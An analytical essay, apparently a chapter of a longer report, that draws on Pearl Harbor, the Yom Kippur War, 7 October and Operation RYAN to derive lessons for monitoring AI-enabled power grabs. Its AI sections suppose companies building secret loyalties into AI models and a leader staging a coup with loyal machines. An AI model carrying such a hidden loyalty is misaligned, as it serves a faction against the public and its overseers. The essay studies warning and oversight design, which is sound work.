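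On 24 September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into zones and report which ships were in each. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the message went to senior officers in Washington, who showed little interest, and neither Kimmel nor Short received it. In mid-November Tokyo asked for reports at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra secrecy. American translators did not finish that message until 3 December, and they did not get to another, which asked about the fleet's defences, until after the attack.

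Even the congressional investigators did not think they could conclude that the zones were a plan for bombing, though they look like one now. Japan was also collecting information on naval installations in Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. Japanese officers questioned by American interrogators after the war did not list the consulate's reports on ship positions among the information the attackers had used. Congress decided that the messages showed a particular interest in the fleet's base and that Washington should have passed them on. The request for ship positions was weak evidence of a planned attack on its own, because a navy that routinely tracks a rival's ships will ask where they are, but the zones and the extra secrecy made it stronger evidence.

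### The warning of 27 November

On 27 November, after negotiations with Japan had broken down, Washington warned both commanders. The Navy told Kimmel to treat its message as a war warning and to expect a Japanese move within days. The Navy listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets. The Army told Short that hostilities were possible at any moment. It ordered him to carry out reconnaissance and whatever else he thought necessary, but without alarming civilians or revealing his intentions.

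Short chose the lowest of his three alert levels, which his standing orders defined as a defence against sabotage and uprisings, "with no threat from without". He reported this to Washington, but nobody told him he had misunderstood, and he took Washington's further messages about sabotage as agreement.

The U.S. Department of Defense's review *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995) explains why Short did nothing about reconnaissance. The Navy had taken over long-range patrols, so he thought the order was a mistake. He assumed that the Navy was flying the patrols, Kimmel assumed that the Army was operating its radar fully, and neither asked. But the Navy flew long patrols only during exercises, and Short had ordered the radar to operate only from 4 to 7 in the morning.

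Kimmel received two more indications in early December, the first about Japan's aircraft carriers. His intelligence officer had no reliable information on four of them and estimated that they were probably in home waters. Ships in port often use short-range radio that distant listeners cannot hear, so radio silence was likely whether the carriers were at anchor or crossing the Pacific. The silence should hardly have changed the estimate of where they were, but it was a good reason to search for them.

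Kimmel also learned that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes and secret papers. Nearly all the experts who later testified said that in those circumstances this meant war. Kimmel said he hadn't considered it vitally important, and he didn't tell Short. Short said nothing else would have affected him more, although his own intelligence staff had heard the same news from other sources and may have told him. In any case, the destruction of the papers pointed to a war with Japan, which everyone already expected, and not to an attack on Hawaii.

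One indication did point to Hawaii. On 6 December the FBI gave both services a transcript of a telephone call in which somebody in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft flights, searchlights and ships. They also discussed flowers, which investigators thought were a code. Short and his intelligence chief thought the call was nothing to get excited about and that the assistant who brought them the transcript was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

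### The last hour

At about 6:30 on the morning of the attack, an American ship sighted a small submarine in the prohibited area outside the harbour. A destroyer and a patrol plane had sunk it by 6:45. Their report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12, and the Navy sent another destroyer to investigate but did not issue an alert.

The radar was due to close at 7:00, but a trainee operator asked to stay on and practise. At 7:02 he saw what looked like a large flight of planes about 130 miles away. He reported it at 7:20 to a lieutenant who was also there to learn the system. The lieutenant had heard that some American planes might be in the area, assumed these were the ones, and did nothing. The attack began at about 7:55.

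The attack killed 2,403 Americans. The radar gave 53 minutes' notice, but the decisions of 27 November had already made it almost useless. The Army's fighters were on four-hour alert, and its anti-aircraft ammunition was stored some distance from the guns. If the lieutenant had reacted faster, ships' crews might have had time to man their guns, but most of the fighters still could not have got into the air.

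### Signals and noise

Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, gave the best-known explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She defined a signal as a piece of evidence that points to the enemy's coming action, and noise as all the irrelevant or contradictory material around it, including evidence that points the wrong way. She argued that the Americans had plenty of signals but could not pick them out from the noise until they knew what had happened.

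There was a lot of noise in 1941. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions intelligence that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier warnings that had come to nothing. Some of the noise was accurate. Japan attacked the Philippines on the same day as Hawaii, so the warning of 27 November was correct about the Philippines but drew attention away from Hawaii.

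Most noise has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so an ideal analyst could ignore it. But Washington had too few linguists to translate everything, and every irrelevant message took some of their time. People also judged relevance by what they already expected. When Kimmel asked his war plans officer about the chance of a surprise air attack on the island, the officer said there was none.

Noise explains the failure in Washington better than the failure in Hawaii. The lieutenant at the radar centre had one large sighting and one believable innocent explanation, not hundreds of messages to choose among, and nobody had told him that war was expected within days. Kimmel and Short likewise could have found out whether the patrols were flying without sorting any evidence. The economist Thomas Schelling seems to have had such failures in mind in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, where his causes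 of surprise include contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

### The Concept

In 1973 Israel held the Egyptian and Syrian fronts with small regular forces and planned to call up its reserves before any major war. The plan depended on advance notice, which Military Intelligence had promised to provide. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had relied on this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for stopping a joint attack with regular forces alone.

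Military Intelligence also assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Israelis call this assumption "the Concept".

This was a reasonable theory of what Egypt needed to win. The historian David Makovsky summarized it as the belief that Egypt "would not start a war it could not win" (quoted in Shalom 2024). But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided to fight for a more limited goal. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay close to it, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect them, and the shock would restart diplomacy on better terms. He did not need the bombers that Israeli analysts were waiting for. American planners had made a similar mistake in 1941, when they found it hard to believe that Japan would start a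 war it couldn't win.

The Concept was like an indicator list with one step wrongly marked as necessary. It also led analysts to discount evidence from the Syrian front. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv on 25 September. By most accounts, he told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces had moved into attack positions. But under the Concept, Syria would not fight without Egypt, and Egypt was not ready, so even a Syrian army in attack positions was no reason for alarm.

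### The exercise and the evacuation

On 1 October the Egyptian army began an exercise called Tahrir 41, which concealed the real preparations. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that, two days before the attack, at least 93% of Egyptian officers were unaware that their country was about to start a war. An Israeli who overheard them would have heard them talking sincerely about an exercise.

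An exercise was very good cover, because an army practising a canal crossing makes most of the preparations it would make for a real one. Egypt had held similar exercises before, including one in May 1973, when Israel prepared for war and no attack came. Once analysts had accepted the exercise as an explanation, they learned almost nothing from seeing more troops and equipment near the canal.

Analysts could still have looked for evidence that an exercise would not explain. The Agranat Commission found that the size of the forces on both fronts and the way they faced were unprecedented. Then, on the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began evacuating its experts and their families from Egypt and Syria. Analysts could try to attribute this to a quarrel between Moscow and its allies, but a military exercise would have given the Soviets no reason to evacuate families from both countries.

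Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, called the evacuation the most serious of the indications but still didn't expect Egypt and Syria to attack, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. On 5 October, the day before the war, his branch put the probability of an attack at "low" and even "lower than low".

### The silent listening devices

Israel had hidden listening devices in Egypt that could tap telephone lines and, by one account, pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Senior officials called them Israel's "insurance policy". In May the devices had helped show that the Egyptian exercise was only an exercise, which convinced officials that they would have at least 48 hours' notice of a war. But the batteries were short-lived and dangerous to replace, and after the Egyptians found some other Israeli equipment that summer,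 Military Intelligence used the devices only intermittently. Only Zeira could order them turned on.

During the first week of October, several of Zeira's officers asked him to switch on the devices. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph says Zeira refused, partly to protect them and partly because he was sure there would be no war. On the morning of 5 October, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines. Zeira answered that they were "totally quiet".

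Bar-Joseph (2013) argues in *The “Special Means of Collection”* that this misunderstanding is the missing explanation for why Israel had so much information but decided not to call up the reserves. The chief of staff, David Elazar, testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. He had reasoned that if they were picking up nothing, everything must be all right.

A rough calculation shows how much the misunderstanding could matter. Suppose Elazar had put the chance of war at 20%, and believed that the devices would detect preparations 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and his estimate would fall to about 2%. If the devices were off, they would be silent whether or not war was coming, so his estimate should have stayed at 20%.

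However, people who were there still disagree about the facts. Zeira says that the devices operated for more than nine hours from the Thursday night before the war, and that the operator heard nothing of value. A former commander says this was only a technical check. The historian Yigal Kipnis sides with Zeira on this point and adds that the Egyptians, who knew that Israel was listening, sent the order to attack by hand in paper envelopes. If so, working devices might have had only a 20% chance of detecting anything. Hearing nothing should then have lowered Elazar's estimate only from 20% to about 17%, so he would have been wrong to take comfort from it even if the devices had been on.

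A spy's warning finally convinced Israel's leaders that war was about to begin. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, gave it to the head of the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad at a meeting in London. At about 4:30 on the morning of 6 October, Zeira informed the army that the attack would come at 18:00, but it came at about 14:00. Israel therefore had nine and a half hours instead of the 48 it had counted on, and mobilised in haste.

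### Rival explanations

The inquiries recommended opposite reforms. After Pearl Harbor, Congress blamed divided responsibility and wanted the Army and Navy to merge their intelligence agencies completely. After the Yom Kippur War, the Agranat Commission blamed Israel's reliance on a single agency to assess intelligence, which meant the prime minister and cabinet never saw a second opinion. Each diagnosis fits its own case, so it is hard to draw a general rule from them.

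In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous and every remedy has drawbacks. Agencies that always assume the worst exhaust their forces and lose credibility. A devil's advocate becomes easy to ignore because everyone knows he was assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Betts also thought that leaders who receive intelligence cause the worst failures more often than the people who collect or analyse it. He recommended modest reforms, along with plans for surviving a surprise.

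Bar-Joseph puts much more weight on one man, Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence. In an interview with Aderet (2023), *The Historian Who Says Israel Didn’t Screw Up the Yom Kippur War*, he describes 1973 as an individual failure rather than a system-wide one. The Agranat Commission partly supports him. It described Zeira as an officer of outstanding ability and great self-confidence who was ready to act as the final arbiter on intelligence. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) mentions a psychological study which suggests that Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity.

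Other Israelis think that blaming Zeira excuses too many other people. The commission noted that the Concept was in place before Zeira took his post, and that his head of research never departed from it in his assessments. Kipnis blames Dayan and Meir more, because they believed that Sadat would wait for a secret diplomatic initiative. Noam Shapira, a former signals officer, says the devices would have changed nothing, since Zeira had enough evidence without them. Even if Bar-Joseph is right about Zeira, replacing him would not fix a warning system in which one official can switch off the main source and let his superiors believe it is on.

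Most research on surprise attacks looks only at failures, but Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) also examines attacks that authorities prevented. Dahl found that general warnings are common but seldom lead to action. Prevention usually requires specific, tactical intelligence about the attack and leaders who are ready to believe it.

He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later. American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF", and suspected this was Midway. They arranged for the base there to report, in a code they expected Japan to read, that its water plant had broken down. Soon a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water. Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, trusted the codebreakers and had his carriers waiting.

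Dahl's explanation fits both surprises well. Kimmel had a general warning that named other places, and Meir ordered full mobilisation once she had a specific one. His explanation is discouraging for anyone who hopes to act on strategic warning about AI, because leaders may ignore a report that conditions are getting more dangerous. But a general warning can justify precautions that need few extra resources. For example, the 1942 commission found that Short had enough partially trained staff to operate the radar around the clock.

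### The effect of hindsight

All of these explanations come from people who knew the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement. He gave participants a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Other groups, told that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in a stalemate, also overestimated the likelihood of the outcome they had heard about.

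He then asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome as more likely than did people who had never been told it, so an investigator can't remove the bias just by trying to be fair.

The congressional investigators accepted that the clues to Pearl Harbor seemed much more significant in hindsight, but still held that Kimmel and Short had enough information to reach the right conclusion. It is hard to know how much hindsight influenced that verdict. The criticism of Short's alert is fairly well founded, because the commanders had a duty to prepare for an air attack whether or not they predicted one. The criticism of officers who missed the meaning of the harbour zones is more doubtful, because nobody has shown how many equally suspicious messages were not followed by an attack.

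People's memories of what they expected also change after the event. The Army Pearl Harbor Board, in the *Critical Period* chapter of its report, found a "startling" contrast between what many of those responsible wrote about an air attack before it happened and what they wrote afterwards. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, found it almost as hard to recall the mood of the Cuban missile crisis, only three years earlier, as the mood of 1941. The most practical protection is to record forecasts and the reasons for them before anyone knows the outcome.

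### 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israel's military published the findings of its inquiry in February 2025, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published its own findings in March.

Many of the findings were familiar from the earlier failures. Israeli officials had believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for a large invasion, but regarded it as an ambition beyond the group's abilities. The military's worst-case scenario was an attack through up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. The night before the attack, Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Officers discussed this and other signs for hours, but similar activity had not led to an attack before, and they did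 not put the border on full alert.

Israel's reforms after 1973 included a Military Intelligence unit to challenge the agency's own assessments, but the unit did not prevent a new Concept from taking hold. This is good evidence for Betts's view that reforms achieve less than reformers hope, though it is not conclusive, because the reforms may have prevented other surprises that nobody heard about. The agencies were also investigating themselves. Hindsight affects this case as much as the others, since an army that collects its enemies' plans will have many that are only ambitions.

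### Lessons for monitoring AI and power

A team that monitors AI and power will have a Concept of its own. It might be that no president could stage a self-coup while most soldiers are human, or that no company could hide a secret loyalty from its own engineers. The team should write down such assumptions and ask how someone could seize power even if they were true. Sadat got around Israel's Concept by fighting a smaller war. Similarly, a president might need only a few hundred loyal machines around the capital if the human soldiers elsewhere stayed in their barracks.

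Once the team has an innocent explanation for a sign, it should work out what else would be true if that explanation were correct. If a ministry says that it is only testing an AI system for emergencies, the test should have an end date, and the ministry should not be dismissing the staff whom the system would replace. A test does not require dismissals, just as a military exercise would not have required the Soviet evacuation. If the available evidence doesn't distinguish the explanations, the team may be able to create a test, as the codebreakers did with Midway's water plant. For example, an inspector could ask the ministry to hand the work back to its staff for one day, which a ministry that is only running a test can do easily.

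Every report of "no indications" should state who looked, when they last looked and how likely they were to notice an indication if there was one. If a company suspended an auditor's access in March, the entry for April should be "not observed" rather than "quiet". It also helps if at least two people can check whether a source is working. Dayan and Elazar could have asked the unit that operated the devices, but they asked Zeira, who had decided not to use them.

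The team should then compare each indicator's lead time with the time a response would take. Suppose a legislature in recess needs ten days to reconvene, and a court needs three weeks to hear an urgent case. An indicator that gives one week's notice would come too late for either, just as the radar warning at Pearl Harbor came too late for fighters on four-hour alert. The team can look for earlier indicators or ask the legislature to adopt a faster emergency procedure, which would be much easier in a quiet year.

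Finally, the sender of a warning should explain what they think it means, and the recipient should reply with what they intend to do. Short's reply revealed the misunderstanding ten days before the attack, but nobody in Washington compared it with the order.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In both cases the defenders knew their enemy. American officials were sure that Japan was the danger and were uncertain only about when and where it would strike. Israel had fought Egypt and Syria six years earlier. Someone who monitors AI does not know which company, agency or politician might attempt a power grab, or whether anybody will, so the initial probability that any particular suspect is planning one is far lower. An analyst who has just read about Pearl Harbor may be too quick to see a plot where none exists.

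The attacks were also unmistakable once they began, and the United States and Israel started to fight back within hours. A president who gains control through procurement contracts and dismissals might never do anything so obvious, and her opponents might disagree for years about whether her actions counted as seizing power.

Zeira may have misled his superiors, but he wanted Israel to survive. In the AI case, the person who controls the source of information may be the one seeking power, and could withhold warnings deliberately. The case for giving several independent bodies their own access to that source is therefore stronger than it was in 1973.

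The United States and Israel also survived and investigated their failures. Congress questioned admirals, and the Agranat Commission recommended that the chief of staff lose his post. After a successful power grab, the new rulers would decide whether anyone investigated it and what the public learned. Monitors would then have no official record to help them improve their list of indicators, so they may have to learn mainly from failed attempts.

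## How conspiratorial thinking corrupts the choice of indicators

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake to that of the officers at Pearl Harbor and see preparations for an attack that nobody is planning. In conspiratorial thinking, people treat almost any observation as evidence of a plot they already assume exists. This can damage a warning system before anyone collects evidence, because whoever writes the indicators decides what will count as suspicious.

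### How a list goes wrong

Suppose an analyst distrusts the chief executive of an AI company and lists the signs that the executive is planning a power grab. Starting with a suspect leads the analyst to assign a higher initial probability of guilt than the evidence supports, though it doesn't change the likelihood ratio of any sign. It also leads the analyst to ask only how well each sign fits a guilty executive, without checking how well it fits an innocent one.

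The analyst then picks signs that the executive already shows. Suppose there are 60 facts that might look suspicious, such as a private meeting with a minister, and each is true of 20% of innocent executives. An innocent executive would show 12 of them on average. If this executive is innocent and the analyst builds his list from her 12, she matches all of them, while other innocent executives match two or three on average. She looks about five times as suspicious as her peers, although she is no different from them. She would get a perfect score whether or not she was plotting, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 1.

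A conspiratorial thinker also ignores how common the signs are among innocent people. Perhaps 95% of plotters keep the details of their best models secret, but so do 76% of innocent executives. Such secrecy would then be only 1.25 times as common among plotters as among innocent executives. If he guesses that 10% of innocent executives are this secretive, he will treat it as 9.5 times as common.

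When he asks the executive about her plans, she denies everything, and he reasons that a plotter would say that. So would an innocent person. Suppose the two groups respond as follows:

| Response | Plotters | Innocent executives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 75% | 70% | 1.07 |
| Silence | 20% | 29% | 0.69 |
| Admission | 5% | 1% | 5 |

The possible responses to a question can't all be evidence of a plot. Each group's percentages add up to 100, so if plotters give one response more often than innocent people do, they must give another less often. An analyst who thinks that denial and silence each double the odds of a plot could raise a 1% estimate to 24% just by asking a suspect five questions, even if the suspect admits nothing.

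Finally, he adds indicators after the fact. When he learns that she has bought a remote farm, he puts "buys remote property" on the list. If half of plotters and 2% of innocent executives buy remote property, the sign would have a ratio of 25, provided he had named it in advance. But if he searched through 100 equally rare details and reported whatever he found, he would have an 87% chance of finding at least one in an innocent executive (1 − 0.98^100). He would almost certainly find one in a plotter too, so the real ratio is about 1.15.

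### Angleton's mole hunt

James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, had good reason to worry about Soviet agents. His friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had been one. In the early 1960s a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, convinced Angleton that the KGB also had an agent inside the CIA, and that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit Golitsyn.

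From then on, any defector who contradicted Golitsyn seemed to prove him right. Yuri Nosenko contradicted him in 1964, and the CIA locked Nosenko up for more than three years before deciding he was genuine. Golitsyn also thought the agent's name began with K. This helped end the career of Peter Karlow, an innocent officer, although many of his colleagues also had names beginning with K. The hunt found no mole. One of Angleton's staff eventually suspected Angleton himself, partly because the hunt had done so much damage to the CIA.

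### Operation RYAN

The KGB made some of the same mistakes on a much larger scale. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", especially those for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that published the speeches, notes that he had no evidence that NATO intended such a strike. The KGB called this new programme RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

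Soviet leaders had some reason to be afraid. Many of them remembered Germany's surprise invasion of 1941. *A Cold War Conundrum*, Fischer's 1997 study for the CIA, describes how American aircraft and warships began approaching Soviet borders in 1981 to keep Moscow guessing. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the KGB thought could reach targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes. Even so, Andropov was unsure of his own theory. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and added, "Maybe I am wrong."

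In February 1983 the KGB sent its foreign stations seven immediate tasks and 13 longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would take shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The Nuclear Museum reports that officers in London also had to watch for unusual numbers of lit windows at night and changes in the price of blood, although British donors were not paid.

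A much fuller list survives from the following year, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some of its entries are sensible, such as the loading of nuclear bombs onto aircraft that are not normally on alert. Others could occur in any busy week, such as crowded parking at the White House or senior officials turning down invitations to receptions. Several entries depend on something happening more than usual, but the list rarely gives a baseline figure.

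The catalogue also treats innocent explanations as grounds for suspicion. It lists museums closing "under the pretext of repair work" and troops staying in their garrisons under the pretext of an exercise. Both are possible, but the catalogue doesn't explain how to recognise a real repair or a real exercise. It includes both faster maintenance at missile sites and a halt to maintenance. A military planner might well order one and then the other, but an observer who doesn't know the normal schedule could find almost any change suspicious. No entry describes a sign that would count against an attack.

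By 1986 the catalogue had grown to 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them at least partly. If each of the 226 appeared by chance in 1% of ordinary weeks, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about nine weeks out of ten. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, reports that the KGB and the East Germans do not seem to have ranked or weighted the indicators. The two services mentioned the danger of false conclusions, but apparently never dealt with it fully.

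Many of the indicators came from imagining how the Soviet bloc would prepare for war. The catalogue includes the mass slaughter of livestock, which makes sense for a country that expects weeks of mobilisation. The United States kept about a third of its strategic nuclear forces on permanent alert and could have launched them without that kind of preparation.

However, RYAN had some merit. Nate Jones, who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, finds that the full catalogue makes the programme look more rational than earlier accounts did. Its observers discovered two aircraft from which an American president could command a nuclear war. The KGB also tried to work out what an attacker would have to do, which is a better starting point than a list of things one suspect has already done.

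### The incentive to report alarms

Most of what outsiders first learned about RYAN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that officers had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more, in what he called a "vicious circle".

Such an incentive can make a report almost worthless. Suppose an officer who reports only what he believes would send an alarm in 60% of fortnights before an attack and 5% of quiet ones, which gives his alarm a likelihood ratio of 12. If he has to send something alarming every fortnight, the alarm arrives whether or not an attack is coming, and the ratio falls to 1. His superiors may not realize this, particularly if several stations send similar reports for the same reason.

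It is unclear how often this happened. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, recalled that RYAN amounted to regular reports that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union, which sounds more like tedious paperwork than escalating fear. But Bakatin did not run the KGB in 1983, and no RYAN report from November 1983 has become public.

Some senior officials saw the problem. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a KGB deputy director, worried about being deceived by faulty indicators. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. He obeyed Moscow and built an elaborate warning system of his own, though in his memoirs he called the war games "a burdensome waste of time".

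### The war scare of 1983

In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the steps for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very tense, because its air force had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people. That year's exercise used new message formats and, unlike earlier ones, simulated the move from normal readiness through the stages of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

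Parts of the Soviet military reacted strongly. American intelligence later learned that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert on 2 November. Commanders ordered them to arm one squadron in each regiment, which could have meant at least 108 aircraft. Another report described preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, knew only part of this at the time. He advised his commander that there was too little evidence to raise the American alert level, so the two sides did not escalate in response to each other.

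In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, completed a secret review based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes its conclusion that the United States might have placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it considered RYAN a major factor in their fear.

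The board also criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984 that had dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. A State Department *Editorial Note* quotes the board's complaint that analysts had defended strong interpretations by "explaining away facts inconsistent with them". According to a memo reproduced in the note, former national security adviser Robert McFarlane remembered President Reagan thinking that the Soviets were either paranoid in ways Americans could not let bother them, or pretending to be afraid, which Americans should be even more prepared to ignore. On this reasoning, no Soviet behaviour could have changed American policy, much as no denial could have cleared Angleton's suspects. But Reagan's diary for 18 November 1983 suggests he was more concerned. He wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one.

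The main sceptic is the historian Simon Miles. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, he argues that in 1983 RYAN was still a research project on how computers might help to detect an attack. About a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew the exercise's script in advance, and a well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings were mostly about domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, which would be strange if Soviet leaders had thought the exercise was hiding a real attack.

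Miles also points out that nearly every account of a near-war depends on Gordievsky. Gordievsky remembered urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found them in the archives. Sergei Akhromeev, who was a senior Soviet general at the time, called Gordievsky's story a self-serving falsification. But Akhromeev had his own reasons to attack a defector, and retired officials may not want to admit that they panicked.

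Some Soviet evidence does suggest that the scare was real. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned publicly that NATO exercises were becoming harder to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. A confidential Soviet military journal repeated this in February 1984. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit had gone on combat alert, but said that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. Even the National Security Archive, which considers the scare real and dangerous, finds no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to launch its weapons.

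Researchers still disagree about how real the 1983 war scare was. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) rejected the idea of a near-war even after the State Department had published Perroots's memo. Fischer's 1997 study concluded that the scare was real, but he has since moved closer to the sceptics. In 2014 he wrote that he and other commentators had been "mesmerized" by Gordievsky's accounts, though he still thought Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the State Department has since deleted 15 pages about the scare from its official history. The archive also published a CIA study that could not determine how far the scare reflected a real fear of imminent nuclear war.

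There is fairly good evidence that parts of the Soviet air force went on unusual alert, but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first. RYAN's role is also doubtful. The alert began on 2 November, about a week before the telegrams Gordievsky remembered, so those telegrams cannot have caused it. Earlier RYAN reports might have added to the general anxiety, but historians would need to see them to know. If Miles is right, RYAN did little harm in 1983 mainly because few people with power trusted it.

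### Do some people see more plots than others?

Random events contain more apparent patterns than people expect. In ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, the chance of getting at least four heads or four tails in a row is about 46%. *Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) tested whether people who see patterns in randomness are also more likely to believe in conspiracies and the supernatural.

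They ran five studies. In the first, people who saw patterns in random coin tosses were more likely to hold such beliefs. In another, the beliefs went with seeing patterns in chaotic paintings but not in structured ones. The researchers also told some participants to look for patterns, which affected their beliefs indirectly, by increasing the number of patterns they saw. In the last study, the researchers influenced how much participants believed in a particular conspiracy theory. This changed how many patterns the participants saw in world events, which predicted their belief in unrelated theories.

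The last two results are worrying for warning teams, whose job is to look for patterns and who might start seeing them everywhere once they believe in one plot. However, other studies have found a weaker connection. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, showed people images of pure noise and found that those who reported seeing objects were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about COVID-19. The same researchers got a less clear result in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* (Müller and Hartmann, 2023), where they tested 723 participants and separated false alarms from a general readiness to answer "yes". The connection was clear for paranormal beliefs, but for conspiracy beliefs it depended on how often the images really contained something. Both connections were small compared with other sources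 of variation.

A famous earlier paper, *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), suggested that powerlessness makes people see false patterns. In some of their six experiments, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reduced participants' sense of control by telling them at random whether their answers to a puzzle were right or wrong. In others, they asked participants to remember a situation they couldn't control. These participants were more likely to see objects in grainy pictures that contained none, and to suspect conspiracies in short stories about ordinary life.

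Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported in 2018 that several ways of changing people's sense of control did not make them see more false patterns. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found no reliable overall effect of lacking control on belief in conspiracies. To prevent false alarms, a monitor therefore shouldn't rely on personality tests or on choosing staff who feel secure. None of these experiments studied professional analysts, who have colleagues to challenge them and weeks to check a suspicion.

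### When suspecting a plot is reasonable

Coups and most other plans to seize power unlawfully are conspiracies. If analysts dismissed every theory about a secret plot, much as most South Koreans dismissed the warning of martial law in 2024, they would miss the plots a warning system is meant to detect.

Philosophers who share this concern argue that we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. M Dentith defends this view, known as particularism, in *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), which defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that includes a conspiracy as an important cause. By this definition, the accepted history of the Watergate scandal is a true conspiracy theory, so calling something a conspiracy theory is not an argument against it.

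Brian Keeley is more suspicious of such theories in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), although he agrees that nobody can rule them all out in advance. He points out that plotters try to mislead investigators, so evidence against a plot can be part of the plot. But when a theory survives for years without good evidence, believers have to distrust more and more people, from officials to journalists to independent experts, to explain why nobody has confirmed it. Eventually they distrust so many sources that they have little reason to believe anything, including the reports on which they based the theory.

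Keeley's argument is stronger when investigators work independently. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has built a secret loyalty into its AI. An auditor, a regulator, a court and a newspaper all investigate and find nothing. If each would miss or hide a real loyalty 40% of the time, and they work independently, the probability falls to about 0.3%. To keep believing in the loyalty, the analyst would have to assume that all four had failed or lied. But if all four relied on the same test results from the company, their findings would amount to a single piece of evidence, and the probability would fall only to about 4%.

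Keeley's argument is strong where institutions are independent, and weaker where one person can influence all of them. This makes it harder to apply to AI and power, because someone seeking power would try to control the courts, the press and the auditors. A plot that relies on AI may also need fewer people to keep quiet, so believing in it requires distrusting fewer of them. Still, an analyst who claims that an auditor is compromised should have evidence about that auditor, such as a payment or a threat, and the auditor's failure to find anything doesn't count.

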